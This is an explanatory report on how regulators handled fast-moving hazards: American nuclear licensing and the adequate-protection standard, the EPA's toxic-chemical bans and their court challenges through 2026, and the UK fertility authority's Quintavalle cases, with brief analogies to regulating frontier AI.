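Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency would want to be responsible for a finished reactor that could not run. Brennan answered that the company was building at its own risk and that the AEC could not consider its investment when deciding on an operating licence. That answer is sound as law, but Douglas's point was about how officials behave. A regulator that first examined a frontier model after its developer had paid to train it would face the same pressure.

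The Fermi reactor started up in 1963. Three years later a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though the accident did not harm the public. The panel had been right to doubt the design, but the AEC could point out that the reactor's safeguards had worked.

### Bigger reactors, too few staff

American utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. One utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. Walker and Wellock attribute the delays to the shortage of qualified staff and the difficulty of the new designs. Manufacturers were selling plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when operating experience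 was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less.

The AEC had relied on the thick building around a reactor to contain the radiation from any accident, but in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that melted fuel in the larger plants might break through it. Safety now depended on preventing a meltdown, and therefore on an emergency system that pumped water into the core if the normal coolant escaped.

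Nobody had tested this system at a realistic scale. The AEC had been planning a test reactor since the early 1960s, but mismanagement, design changes and reduced funding delayed it. The AEC also diverted money from this and other safety research to the fast breeder programme. When researchers ran small preliminary tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The test core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result was far from conclusive. The AEC kept the result from the public and even from the Joint Committee while it looked for a quick solution.

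In this case the AEC put growth ahead of safety in its research budget and its handling of information, and courts are unlikely to see such choices. In a lawsuit over a licence, a court can review the reasons an agency gives, but it can seldom find out what an experiment would have shown if the agency chose not to fund it.

### Calvert Cliffs

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. Until then, the AEC had mainly examined radiation. Under its new rules, licensing boards were to ignore other environmental questions unless someone raised them at a hearing, and many hearings already under way could not consider them at all. If another agency certified that a plant met its water-quality standards, the AEC would not investigate further.

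Opponents of a plant on Chesapeake Bay challenged the rules and won in the D.C. Circuit in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). Judge J. Skelly Wright called the AEC's approach a "total abdication of responsibility". He held that environmental protection was now part of the AEC's basic mandate, so it could not sit back "like an umpire" and wait for objections. It had to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental harm, even if the plant met every other agency's standards.

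The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, chose not to appeal. Licensing largely stalled for more than a year while the staff rewrote the rules and prepared environmental statements. Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) treated the ruling as a warning to every federal agency.

The judges of 1961 had deferred to the AEC's interpretation of its own technical statute. Wright was enforcing procedures that Congress had imposed on the whole government, so he saw no reason to defer to the AEC on them. But he could only make the AEC consider the environment, not tell it how much weight to give it. In 1989 another appeals court held that a finding of adequate protection, the safety test, did not excuse the NRC from environmental review, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989) records.

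### The 1974 split

By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that one agency should not both promote and regulate it, according to a short history by the NRC. The Energy Reorganization Act of that year abolished the AEC and moved its research, promotion and weapons work to a new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC took over licensing and inspection in January 1975, along with the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and "adequate protection" standard.

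The split is hard to evaluate because the market for reactors collapsed at the same time. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, when the NRC was too new to have had much influence. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed sharply after the oil shock of 1973, and high interest rates made large plants expensive to finance. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Construction costs also rose steeply among American plants begun in the late 1960s, years before the split, according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016) by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus.

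Plants also took longer to build. Those that opened around 1970 had typically taken five or six years, while many that opened in the late 1980s had taken more than ten. The split of the AEC cannot explain much of the delay, because work on most of the slow plants began before it or soon after. Utilities slowed some projects because they no longer needed the power, and builders had to redesign others after the accident at Three Mile Island.

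In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The AEC had approved the reactor's construction and the NRC had licensed its operation. Little radiation escaped, but it was the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that "some of the old promotional philosophy still influences the regulatory practices" of the NRC. This finding is probably the best direct evidence of the split's early effect. It suggests that four years of separation had not changed the habits of staff who moved from the AEC to the NRC.

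The NRC issued no further full-power licences until August 1980 and ordered extensive changes to equipment and training. The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experts inspect member companies' plants. Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell steeply over the next two decades. The accident explains the timing of these reforms much better than the reorganisation. Separation may still have made the response stricter, because the NRC had no reactor programme to protect. But nobody can know how the AEC would have reacted.

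### What adequate protection may cost

A regulator of a fast-moving technology has to decide whether old products must meet new standards. In nuclear regulation, backfitting means ordering a change to the design, equipment or operation of a plant that already has a licence. The AEC's 1970 rule allowed it to require a backfit that would add substantial protection.

The Kemeny commission complained that the rule had not made the NRC examine systematically whether older plants needed improvement. But in 1985 the chairman of an NRC reform task force reported that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might sometimes have reduced safety. That year the NRC changed the rule so that, in most cases, the extra protection from a backfit had to justify its cost.

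The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, sued. It argued that the NRC could never take costs into account when ordering a backfit. The NRC replied that it could do so for improvements beyond the legal minimum. In D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), Judge Abner Mikva divided the NRC's authority into two tiers:

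- The NRC must ensure adequate protection. It may not consider cost either in deciding what this requires or in enforcing it.
- The NRC may also order safety measures beyond adequate protection. Here it is free to weigh costs against benefits, because it does not have to act at all.

Mikva noted that the clause on adequate protection mentioned only health and safety, although Congress had written cost-benefit tests into other statutes since the 1930s. He also relied on the AEC's past statements, including a 1973 ruling that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed".

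The rule itself came close to this scheme, but the NRC had told the court that it would consider cost when tightening its definition of adequate protection. The judges vacated the whole rule as "an exemplar of ambiguity and vagueness" and suspected the NRC had made it vague on purpose. The NRC rewrote it in 1988, and the court upheld the revision the next year, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989) reports.

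Judge Stephen Williams agreed that the rule needed clarification but thought the court did not need to ban costs from the first tier, since the NRC was not claiming a right to consider them there. He imagined a severe energy shortage in which an expensive safety measure could lead to more deaths than it prevented. He also argued that the advocacy group's position would have been worse, because if a safety device were cheap to fit in a new plant but very expensive in an old one, an NRC that could never consider cost would have to require it everywhere or nowhere.

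The decision gave safety a clear legal priority over cost, but only up to a level of "adequate protection" that the NRC sets itself. Disputes about cost therefore became disputes about whether a measure was needed to reach that level. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, the NRC decided that American plants needed portable backup equipment for adequate protection, so it could order the equipment regardless of cost. Its staff also proposed external filters for the vents of some reactors, but they defended the filters as a worthwhile improvement beyond adequate protection, and the commissioners declined to order them.

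"Adequate protection" is as vague as the Interstate Commerce Act's "reasonable and just", but it has damaged the regulator much less. The NRC applies the standard before a plant may run, so a company that disputes its judgement normally has to wait for the dispute to be settled, whereas a railroad could keep charging the disputed rate.

### The push for faster approval

The ADVANCE Act became law on 9 July 2024, after the Senate passed it by 88 votes to two. U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2024) incorporates its amendments. Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Congress also cut the hourly fees for companies developing advanced reactors, made it easier for the NRC to hire specialists, and set a 25-month limit for decisions on some reactors planned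 at existing nuclear sites.

The act required the new mission statement to remain consistent with adequate protection, and it did not give the NRC the AEC's old duty to promote the industry. But Congress did not specify when a limit on nuclear energy is unnecessary. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the change would encourage the NRC to put the industry's interests ahead of safety.

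President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. It directed the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations, with drafts due in February 2026 and final rules that November. It also told the NRC to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer. The dispute over that assumption is older than the NRC. Walker and Wellock recount that by the early 1940s most scientists had rejected the idea of a harmless dose, at least for genetic damage. In 2021, the NRC refused petitions to abandon the assumption.

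The order required the NRC to reorganise and cut jobs, although teams that license new reactors could grow. It also required the NRC to shrink the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum needed for its statutory duties. The president could not abolish the committee by order because Congress had written it into law after the Fermi dispute. The NRC's most senior career official left in the summer of 2025. By August, only three of the five commissioners' seats were filled, because one commissioner had resigned and the president had dismissed another.

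A companion order partly reversed the 1974 separation. It expanded the Department of Energy's role in authorising experimental reactors outside its own laboratories and set a goal of having three running by 4 July 2026. These reactors do not need an NRC licence. The department also promotes nuclear power, so one agency again both promotes and regulates them.

Executive Order 14300 accuses the NRC of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the drawbacks of having fewer reactors. It says that 133 of the reactors the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, while only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. There is a good argument for this criticism, because commissioners can expect blame for an accident but not for deaths from the pollution of a coal plant that a reactor might have replaced. The NRC also has little financial reason to be quick,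 since companies pay for most of its work by the hour or through annual fees.

The count of reactors is much weaker evidence. The NRC, not the AEC, issued the permits from 1975 to 1978, so the order's dates do not mark a change from a permissive regulator to a cautious one. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, and utilities finished only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC took about four years to license those two. Construction then took more than 11 years, and the total cost rose to more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Faster licensing would not have saved most of the other 12, which their owners shelved or abandoned after approval.

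This reply has limits too, because safety rules affect construction costs as well as the length of the review, and lists of licences leave out companies that never applied. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that constantly changing requirements caused much of the rise in costs during the 1970s and 1980s.

The NRC can work faster. In December 2025 its staff completed the safety review for TerraPower's construction permit in Wyoming after about 18 months, well ahead of the original schedule. TerraPower was founded by Bill Gates, and its reactor, like Fermi, is a fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists accused the NRC of rushing and criticised the lack of a conventional containment building. The 1961 ruling allows the NRC to leave some of the remaining safety questions until TerraPower applies to run the plant.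 By then the company will have spent billions, which is the situation Douglas feared.

The executive order also asks the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The NRC can do this when considering measures beyond the legal minimum. If it used those benefits to lower the minimum, an opponent could cite the 1987 decision against it. The end of *Chevron* deference does not weaken that precedent, because Mikva interpreted the statute without deferring to the agency. However, the NRC could cite Williams's view that this part of the opinion was unnecessary. The NRC could more easily defend relaxing the radiation limits on scientific grounds, but it would have to explain what had changed since 2021.

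## The EPA and toxic chemicals

American nuclear regulators must secure adequate protection whatever it costs, but the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the EPA to prevent "unreasonable" risks from industrial chemicals, which meant weighing harm to health against the cost of avoiding it. In 1989 the EPA used the act to ban most products containing asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. A federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in 1991. The EPA did not finish another rule of this kind until 2019, three years after Congress had rewritten the act.

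### What the 1976 act required

The act covers most chemicals except those regulated under other laws, such as pesticides and medicines. About 62,000 were already on the market when the EPA began its reviews, and companies could keep selling them unless the agency intervened. To do so under section 6, the EPA needed a "reasonable basis to conclude" that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk. It could then choose from a list of measures, from a warning label to a total ban, but had to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements".

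Congress did not define "unreasonable risk." It told the EPA to consider a chemical's effects on health and the environment, its benefits, the available substitutes, and the consequences for the economy, small business and innovation, but did not say how much weight to give each.

It also subjected the EPA's rules to stricter court review than most agency rules face. A company could challenge a new rule directly in a regional appeals court, which had to set the rule aside unless "substantial evidence" in the agency's record supported it. Courts usually reserve that test for formal proceedings.

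The EPA had trouble getting evidence of chemicals' risks. It could make a company test a chemical only by writing a separate rule, and it usually had to find first that the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk, so it needed some evidence of danger before it could demand more. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit softened this requirement by accepting any more-than-theoretical basis for suspicion. The EPA could instead base a test rule on large production and widespread exposure, but in 1990 the Fifth Circuit sent back such a rule for cumene, an industrial chemical, because the agency had not explained what counted as "substantial". By 2005 the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

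### The 1989 asbestos rule

The EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering action on asbestos. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies and held public meetings. In 1986 the agency concluded that asbestos posed an unreasonable risk and proposed several ways of restricting it. Over the next two years it updated its data, took further comments and allowed cross-examination. The final rule, issued in July 1989, would have ended most uses in stages between 1990 and 1996.

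The EPA estimated that the rule would save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 if it discounted future lives as economists discount future money. The rule would cost about $450 million to $800 million, depending on the price of substitutes. That is between $2 million and $5.5 million for each life saved.

The cost per life saved varied widely between products. Brakes and similar parts accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives saved, at a relatively low cost. Water and sewage pipe accounted for more than a quarter of the total cost but only about three of the lives saved, at $43 million to $76 million each.

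### Why the court rejected it

Asbestos companies challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a three-judge panel agreed that the EPA could use the act against a hazard that spanned many industries, but sent almost the whole rule back to the agency.

The judges' main legal objection was that the EPA had skipped milder measures. It had compared a ban with no further regulation, and the five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates. The judges held that it should have started with the least burdensome measure and worked upwards, estimating the costs and benefits of each. It could impose a ban only if nothing milder would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They also held that the EPA had to weigh risk against cost when deciding whether a risk was "unreasonable". The EPA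 had defended a ban on asbestos shingles that would cost at least $23.7 million and save less than a third of a statistical life, and the judges took this as proof that its economic review was meaningless.

Other objections concerned the evidence:

- The EPA had not properly examined the dangers of substitutes. It admitted that making plastic pipe might carry a cancer risk similar to that of asbestos pipe. A study it had commissioned from mechanical engineers also raised doubts about whether new brake materials would be safe in older cars.
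- It had counted benefits for only 13 years and then used unquantified later benefits to justify very high costs.
- It had discounted lives from the date of exposure to asbestos, although the diseases appear many years later.

On procedure, the judges criticised the EPA for refusing cross-examination of some of its witnesses, but they would not have overturned the rule for that alone. They considered it more serious that the EPA had not told the public until after the hearings that it would rely on "analogous exposure" estimates, which used exposure in similar activities where direct data were missing. For some products, these estimates made up most of the EPA's analysis.

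The criticism about brakes was strong, since a worse brake could kill more people than the asbestos it replaced. The judges wrote that they would have been tempted to uphold this part of the ban if the challengers had disputed only the estimates of lives and costs. Their demand for a calculation at every step was more questionable. They accepted that Congress had not asked for an exhaustive cost-benefit analysis, but their demand would have required the EPA to produce something close to one for each product.

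A month later the court clarified that the ban survived only for products that nobody was making, importing or processing in the United States when the EPA issued it (Environmental Law Reporter, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, 1991).

### Why the EPA stopped

The GAO counted five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals that the EPA had restricted under the act by 2005, all before the ruling. They were asbestos, aerosol propellants that damage the ozone layer, wastes containing dioxin, a chromium compound used in cooling systems, and PCBs, a group of industrial fluids that Congress had ordered the agency to ban. The EPA added none between the ruling and the 2016 amendments. In 1994 it proposed banning lead fishing sinkers but never completed the ban, so Rothschild (2024) slightly overstates the change in writing that after 1991 the EPA never again sought to use the act to prohibit a chemical's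 use.

The EPA was already slow before the ruling. Excluding PCBs, it had restricted four chemicals or chemical groups in 15 years. At that pace it would have restricted six or seven more by 2016. It restricted none, which its earlier slowness does not fully explain.

Money and politics explain some of the early delay. Under President Reagan, Anne Gorsuch cut the EPA's budget by more than a fifth. The White House budget office later pressed the agency to leave asbestos to other regulators, and in early 1985 the EPA briefly agreed. But the agency stayed inactive on existing chemicals under presidents of both parties, including for eight years under Carol Browner, who was willing to fight industry over air pollution.

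The EPA's regulation of new chemicals also counts against an explanation based only on money or leadership. Companies had to notify the agency before making a new chemical, and the agency could restrict the chemical without first proving that it posed an unreasonable risk. The GAO found that by 2005 the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals it had reviewed. The same agency, under the same administrators, did far more where the legal test was easier. The comparison is imperfect because companies give up a chemical more readily when they haven't yet built a market for it.

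Missing data probably limited the EPA more than its budget did. In 1998 the agency found that 43% of the chemicals produced in the largest volumes had no publicly available basic toxicity data, and only 7% had a full set. The EPA could not have written a defensible ban on most of these chemicals under any reading of section 6.

But lack of data cannot explain what happened to asbestos, one of the most studied hazards in the world. The court had explained what the EPA's analysis lacked, and the agency could have redone it for brakes but chose not to. The government also did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. No other court therefore tested the panel's reading of the act, and any company challenging a new ban could try to bring its case in the same circuit. The ruling best explains why the EPA gave up on bans, while the agency's weak power to demand tests better explains why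 it had so few other chemicals ready to restrict.

American asbestos consumption fell anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s, largely because of victims' lawsuits and stricter workplace limits. The ruling may have caused more deaths through less notorious chemicals, which nobody had a reason to stop using, than through asbestos.

### What Congress changed in 2016

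The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act passed the House by 403 votes to 12 and became law in June 2016. It kept the general approach but rewrote the clauses that had caused most of the problems.

- The EPA now evaluates a chemical's risk before deciding what to do about it. It must ignore costs and other "nonrisk factors" in the evaluation, and must consider groups at particular risk, such as workers and children. It judges the chemical under its "conditions of use", meaning the ways in which people are known, intended or reasonably expected to make, use and dispose of it.
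- If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must restrict the chemical to the extent "necessary" to remove that risk. Congress deleted the words "least burdensome". The EPA still has to consider costs when choosing a restriction, and before banning a use it must consider whether workable alternatives will be available.
- Deadlines replaced open-ended discretion. The EPA has three years for an evaluation, with a possible six-month extension. It then has two years to issue a final rule, which it can extend by up to two more.
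- It can demand tests by order, without writing a rule, and can do so to obtain data for an evaluation before it has found any sign of risk.
- A company can no longer start making a new chemical just because the review period has run out. The EPA must first reach a decision on its safety.

Congress corrected the wording that the Fifth Circuit had relied on, but it did not define "unreasonable risk", and it kept substantial-evidence review. Judges therefore still apply much the same test to the agency's work.

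The power to order tests has made the clearest difference. In January 2021 the EPA ordered tests on nine chemicals it was about to evaluate, without writing a rule for each. The deadlines worked less well, as the agency finished only one of its first ten evaluations within the extended limit of three and a half years. But in 2024 it issued final rules on five of those ten chemicals, after restricting none in the 25 years before the amendments. The five were chrysotile asbestos, the last type still imported into the United States, and four industrial chemicals, including solvents.

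### The new rules in court

The first disputes were about what an evaluation should cover. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit held that the EPA could not leave out "legacy uses", such as old insulation still in buildings (EPA, 2021). The agency then split its asbestos evaluation in two and dealt first with chrysotile in current use.

The most important test so far has been methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers whose vapour can kill. In 2019 the EPA banned it in consumer paint strippers, and the Second Circuit rejected challenges to that narrow rule. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026) describes what followed. In 2020 the EPA examined 53 uses separately, assumed that workers wore protective equipment, and found an unreasonable risk in 47. Under President Biden it instead made one finding for the whole chemical and stopped assuming that workers wore protective equipment. Its 2024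 rule phased out all but 13 uses.

On 15 September 2026, the Fifth Circuit unanimously struck down the rule and the finding behind it in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. The court held that the EPA had to assess each use and account for protective equipment where the record showed that workers wore it. The judges also held the EPA's change of method against it, because they wanted more explanation than a new reading of the statute.

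The EPA had set a short-term exposure limit for methylene chloride of 16 parts per million, while the workplace regulator's limit was 125. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride* reports that the Fifth Circuit judges criticised the agency for basing its figure on one study of 12 people. For long-term exposure, the agency had relied on one study of rats and set aside three of humans because it thought they had flaws. The court held that the agency could not exclude the human studies completely.

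The court's reading of "unreasonable risk" may matter more than its criticism of these studies. It called the phrase a "prudential baseline set by the statute" and, citing *Loper Bright*, decided for itself that the EPA had set the baseline too low. But *Loper Bright* itself lists "reasonable" among the words that can signal discretion, so another appeals court could plausibly read the same words as allowing the EPA to use its judgement.

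The court also found that the EPA had not shown why a near-total ban was "necessary" when it could have revised the existing workplace limit. Mondaq notes that the judges did not bring back the "least burdensome" test. In practice, though, an agency that wants a ban in the Fifth Circuit must again explain in detail why milder rules would fail.

The government weakened its own defence in May 2025, after a change of president, when it told the court that it would no longer argue for two of its earlier positions at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). The parties have until 14 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

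The EPA's March 2024 rule banned several uses of chrysotile asbestos, with long phase-out periods for some chlorine plants. In June 2025 the agency announced that it would reconsider the rule, which it expected to take about 30 months. It dropped the plan in July after protests, according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban* (2025). Industry groups argued that the restrictions were stricter than necessary, while unions and health campaigners wanted them to go further. At a June 2026 hearing on challenges to the rule, the government's lawyer questioned whether the EPA could ever ban a chemical if it could not ban asbestos, according to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), one of the challengers.

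The court did not answer her, because on 19 November 2026 it dismissed every challenge on the ground that none of the groups had shown that the rule injured them or their members. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026) explains that the trade associations had assumed their injury was obvious and offered evidence too late. Olin, a chlorine producer that could probably have shown its own injury, had withdrawn in May. The ban remains in force, 35 years after the first one was overturned, but this is very little evidence of whether the EPA's reasoning would satisfy a court. The ban also does not cover the asbestos already in homes and schools, which the agency is handling separately.

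Three other rules from 2024 are also in court. The case on perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, is before the Fifth Circuit, which must follow *East Fork*. The other two are before the Third and Eighth Circuits, which do not have to follow it, and the EPA is reconsidering its position in both of those cases.

The amendments have therefore done more to end the EPA's inaction than to keep its bans from being struck down in court. Deadlines and testing orders got the EPA to finish evaluations and issue rules. But the phrase "unreasonable risk" still has no agreed meaning, and each new administration has changed how the agency measures it.

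### How other balancing tests have fared

The FRONTIER Act, one of the federal AI bills, also contains a risk-benefit test, and rules issued under such tests have fared poorly in the Fifth Circuit. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which also regulates "unreasonable" risks under substantial-evidence review, lost there over swimming-pool slides in 1978 and formaldehyde insulation in 1983. In the insulation case, as in *East Fork*, the judges objected to heavy reliance on a single rat study.

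Agencies have often done better in court under statutes that limit the role of cost in their decisions. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld most of a workplace limit on cotton dust because the law required the safest feasible standard and did not require a comparison of costs and benefits. In 2001 it held unanimously that the EPA must ignore costs when setting national air-quality standards. An agency that has to weigh costs against benefits must defend its estimates of harm, cost and the effect of each alternative, and a court can overturn the rule because of an error in any of them. But an agency that does not have to weigh costs can still lose if it cannot show a serious danger. In 1980 the Supreme Court overturned a workplace limit on benzene because the regulator had not first found that existing exposure posed a significant risk.

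How much proof a statute requires also matters. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's decision to list PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals, under the law on cleaning up polluted sites. That law covers substances that "may present substantial danger". Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS* reports that the judges interpreted the phrase for themselves and still sided with the agency, and that they rejected a challenge to its cost-benefit analysis. "Substantial danger" is no more precise than "unreasonable risk", but "may" allows the EPA to act before proving that the danger exists. The listing was also milder than a ban, since it mainly creates reporting duties and helps to recover clean-up costs.

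The choice of court may have helped too. Congress sends every challenge to a rule under the clean-up law to the D.C. Circuit, but a company challenging a rule under the Toxic Substances Control Act can also sue in the circuit where it has its main place of business, which for the many chemical companies based in Texas is the Fifth Circuit.

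## The UK's regulator of fertility treatment and embryo research

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses fertility clinics and embryo research in the United Kingdom. Parliament created it in 1990 to oversee a fast-changing science that many people thought immoral. The wording of some of its powers was as vague as the phrase "reasonable and just" in the Interstate Commerce Act or "unreasonable risk" in the American chemicals law. But opponents of embryo research failed in both 2003 and 2005 to persuade the country's highest court to read those powers narrowly.

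### What Parliament settled in 1990

In 1978 doctors in England delivered the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the fertilisation of an egg outside the body. The government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. In 1984 the committee proposed a licensing body and a 14-day limit on growing embryos in the laboratory. The next year a bill to ban embryo research won a large majority in its first Commons vote, but it later ran out of time.

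Parliament passed a full statute in 1990, which the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)* calls the world's first comprehensive national policy on the use of human embryos. Section 3 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* prohibited anyone from creating, keeping or using an embryo outside the body without a licence. Some things remained illegal even with one:

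- keeping or using an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak, the first trace of the body's head-to-tail axis. The Act treats the streak as appearing no later than 14 days after the egg and sperm are mixed, not counting time in storage.
- placing a human embryo in an animal.
- replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, which is one form of cloning.
- keeping or using an embryo in any way that ministers had prohibited by regulation, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament.

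Parliament left most other decisions to the HFEA. It could license practices it considered "necessary or desirable" for providing treatment, and research it considered necessary for one of the purposes listed in the Act, such as understanding miscarriage. It also wrote a code of practice for clinics and could issue binding directions. Between a third and a half of its members had to be doctors or people involved in embryo research.

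Parliament itself decided the most divisive question, whether to allow embryo research at all. The bill contained two versions of the relevant clause, one allowing research and one banning it. In April 1990 MPs voted without party instructions and chose to allow research by 364 to 193.

### How British judicial review works

A British court can overturn a public body's decision on three main grounds. Illegality means the body misunderstood its powers or exceeded them. Irrationality means no reasonable body could have made the decision. Procedural unfairness covers failings such as refusing to hear the person affected. If a challenge succeeds, the court usually cancels the decision and tells the body to reconsider.

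Britain never had an equivalent of *Chevron*, and its judges decide for themselves what a statute means. They are much more reluctant to question a regulator's scientific judgement. In 2002 judges upheld the HFEA's refusal to let a patient have more than three embryos implanted, because they thought scientists could reasonably disagree about the issue.

No British court can strike down an Act of Parliament. Judges can declare an Act incompatible with human rights, but it stays in force until Parliament changes it. While Britain belonged to the European Union, judges also had to set aside statutes that conflicted with EU law. So opponents of the HFEA could not argue that the legislature had delegated too much power, as American litigants can.

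Challengers in Britain can sue without showing an injury. They need only a "sufficient interest" in the matter, and courts usually accept that a serious campaign group has one. This rule allowed opponents of embryo research to bring both of the leading cases on the HFEA's powers.

### Cloned embryos

The 1990 Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". At the time, fertilisation was the only known way to make a human embryo. By the late 1990s, scientists had a possible second way in cell nuclear replacement, the technique that produced Dolly the sheep. A scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with that of a body cell and stimulates the egg to develop without fertilisation.

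The Pro-Life Alliance, an anti-abortion party, argued that the Act therefore did not cover these embryos. In November 2001 the High Court agreed, in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*. The ruling meant nobody needed a licence to create a cloned human embryo or place one in a woman. Parliament passed an emergency law against reproductive cloning less than three weeks later.

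The appeal judges reversed the ruling in January 2002. The case then went to the House of Lords, whose senior judges, the Law Lords, acted as the highest court until 2009. In March 2003, they unanimously held in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* that the Act covered cloned embryos.

Their method is called purposive interpretation. Lord Bingham wrote that a court must give effect to Parliament's purpose and should read a disputed clause in the context of the whole statute and the history behind it. If judges read every clause literally, drafters would have to provide for "every contingency", and a judge could still frustrate Parliament's purpose.

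Bingham applied this to the definition, reasoning that Parliament had passed the Act to protect live human embryos outside the body. Parliament had used the words "where fertilisation is complete" to mark when protection began, not to exclude embryos made in other ways. A cloned embryo was the same kind of thing as the embryos Parliament had in mind, so the Act applied to it. Bingham accepted that this reasoning had limits. A law about dogs could not apply to cats, he wrote, but it could apply to an animal that people came to regard as a dog only after the law was passed.

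The Alliance also argued that if the Act did apply, it banned the technique, because no licence could authorise replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell. The judges answered that scientists were replacing the nucleus of an egg, which was not yet an embryo. They read this prohibition almost literally, although they had interpreted the Act's definition of an embryo according to its purpose. In 2004 the HFEA issued its first licence to create cloned human embryos, to a team in Newcastle.

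### Tissue typing

The second case concerned Zain Hashmi, a boy from Leeds who had beta thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, and needed regular transfusions. His best hope was a transplant from a sibling with matching tissue. His parents wanted a clinic to create embryos by IVF, remove a cell from each, and test it for both the disorder and tissue type. The odds of finding a suitable embryo were poor. In the first round, only one of the 15 embryos was a tissue match, and it carried the thalassaemia gene, according to *Reproductive Opportunities and Regulatory Challenges*.

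The HFEA agreed to license the tests. Comment on Reproductive Ethics, a campaign group led by Josephine Quintavalle, challenged the licence. The Act let the HFEA license tests to establish whether embryos were "suitable" to be placed in a woman, as part of services for "assisting women to carry children". By the end of the case, the group accepted that clinics could test embryos for genetic disease. But it argued that tissue typing was for the sick brother's benefit and did nothing to help the mother carry a child. In December 2002 the High Court agreed with the group, in *Regina (Quintaville) v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority*.

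The appeal judges reversed that decision too, and in April 2005 the Law Lords unanimously upheld the licence in *Quintavalle v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority*. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the meaning of "suitable" depends entirely on context, just as a suitable hat for Royal Ascot differs from a suitable hat for a cattle market. A mother could reasonably think an embryo unsuitable because it would not help her son. Hoffmann also noted that the Warnock committee had expected new techniques and had wanted a specialist body to decide which were acceptable.

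This gave the HFEA broad discretion. BMJ's *Law lords give the go ahead for creation of "saviour siblings"* reported that the power was wide enough to cover even selection on social grounds, such as a preference for one sex. Lord Brown thought that the HFEA was unlikely to allow this, and that Parliament could quickly stop the practice by regulation if it did.

The HFEA used its discretion cautiously at first. In 2002 it refused tissue typing to another family because their son's blood disorder did not appear to be inherited, so the test would not have benefited the embryo. In 2004 it stopped requiring that the embryo benefit.

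### Were the judges legislating?

The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports embryo research, reported that the ProLife Alliance accused the Law Lords of making a political decision in 2003. It also noted that the appeal judges had admitted to straining the words of the definition, but the Law Lords had not. In *Quintavalle*, Cherkassky makes a similar criticism of the 2005 ruling, arguing that the judges interpreted the Act too widely when they let a mother choose embryos by tissue type.

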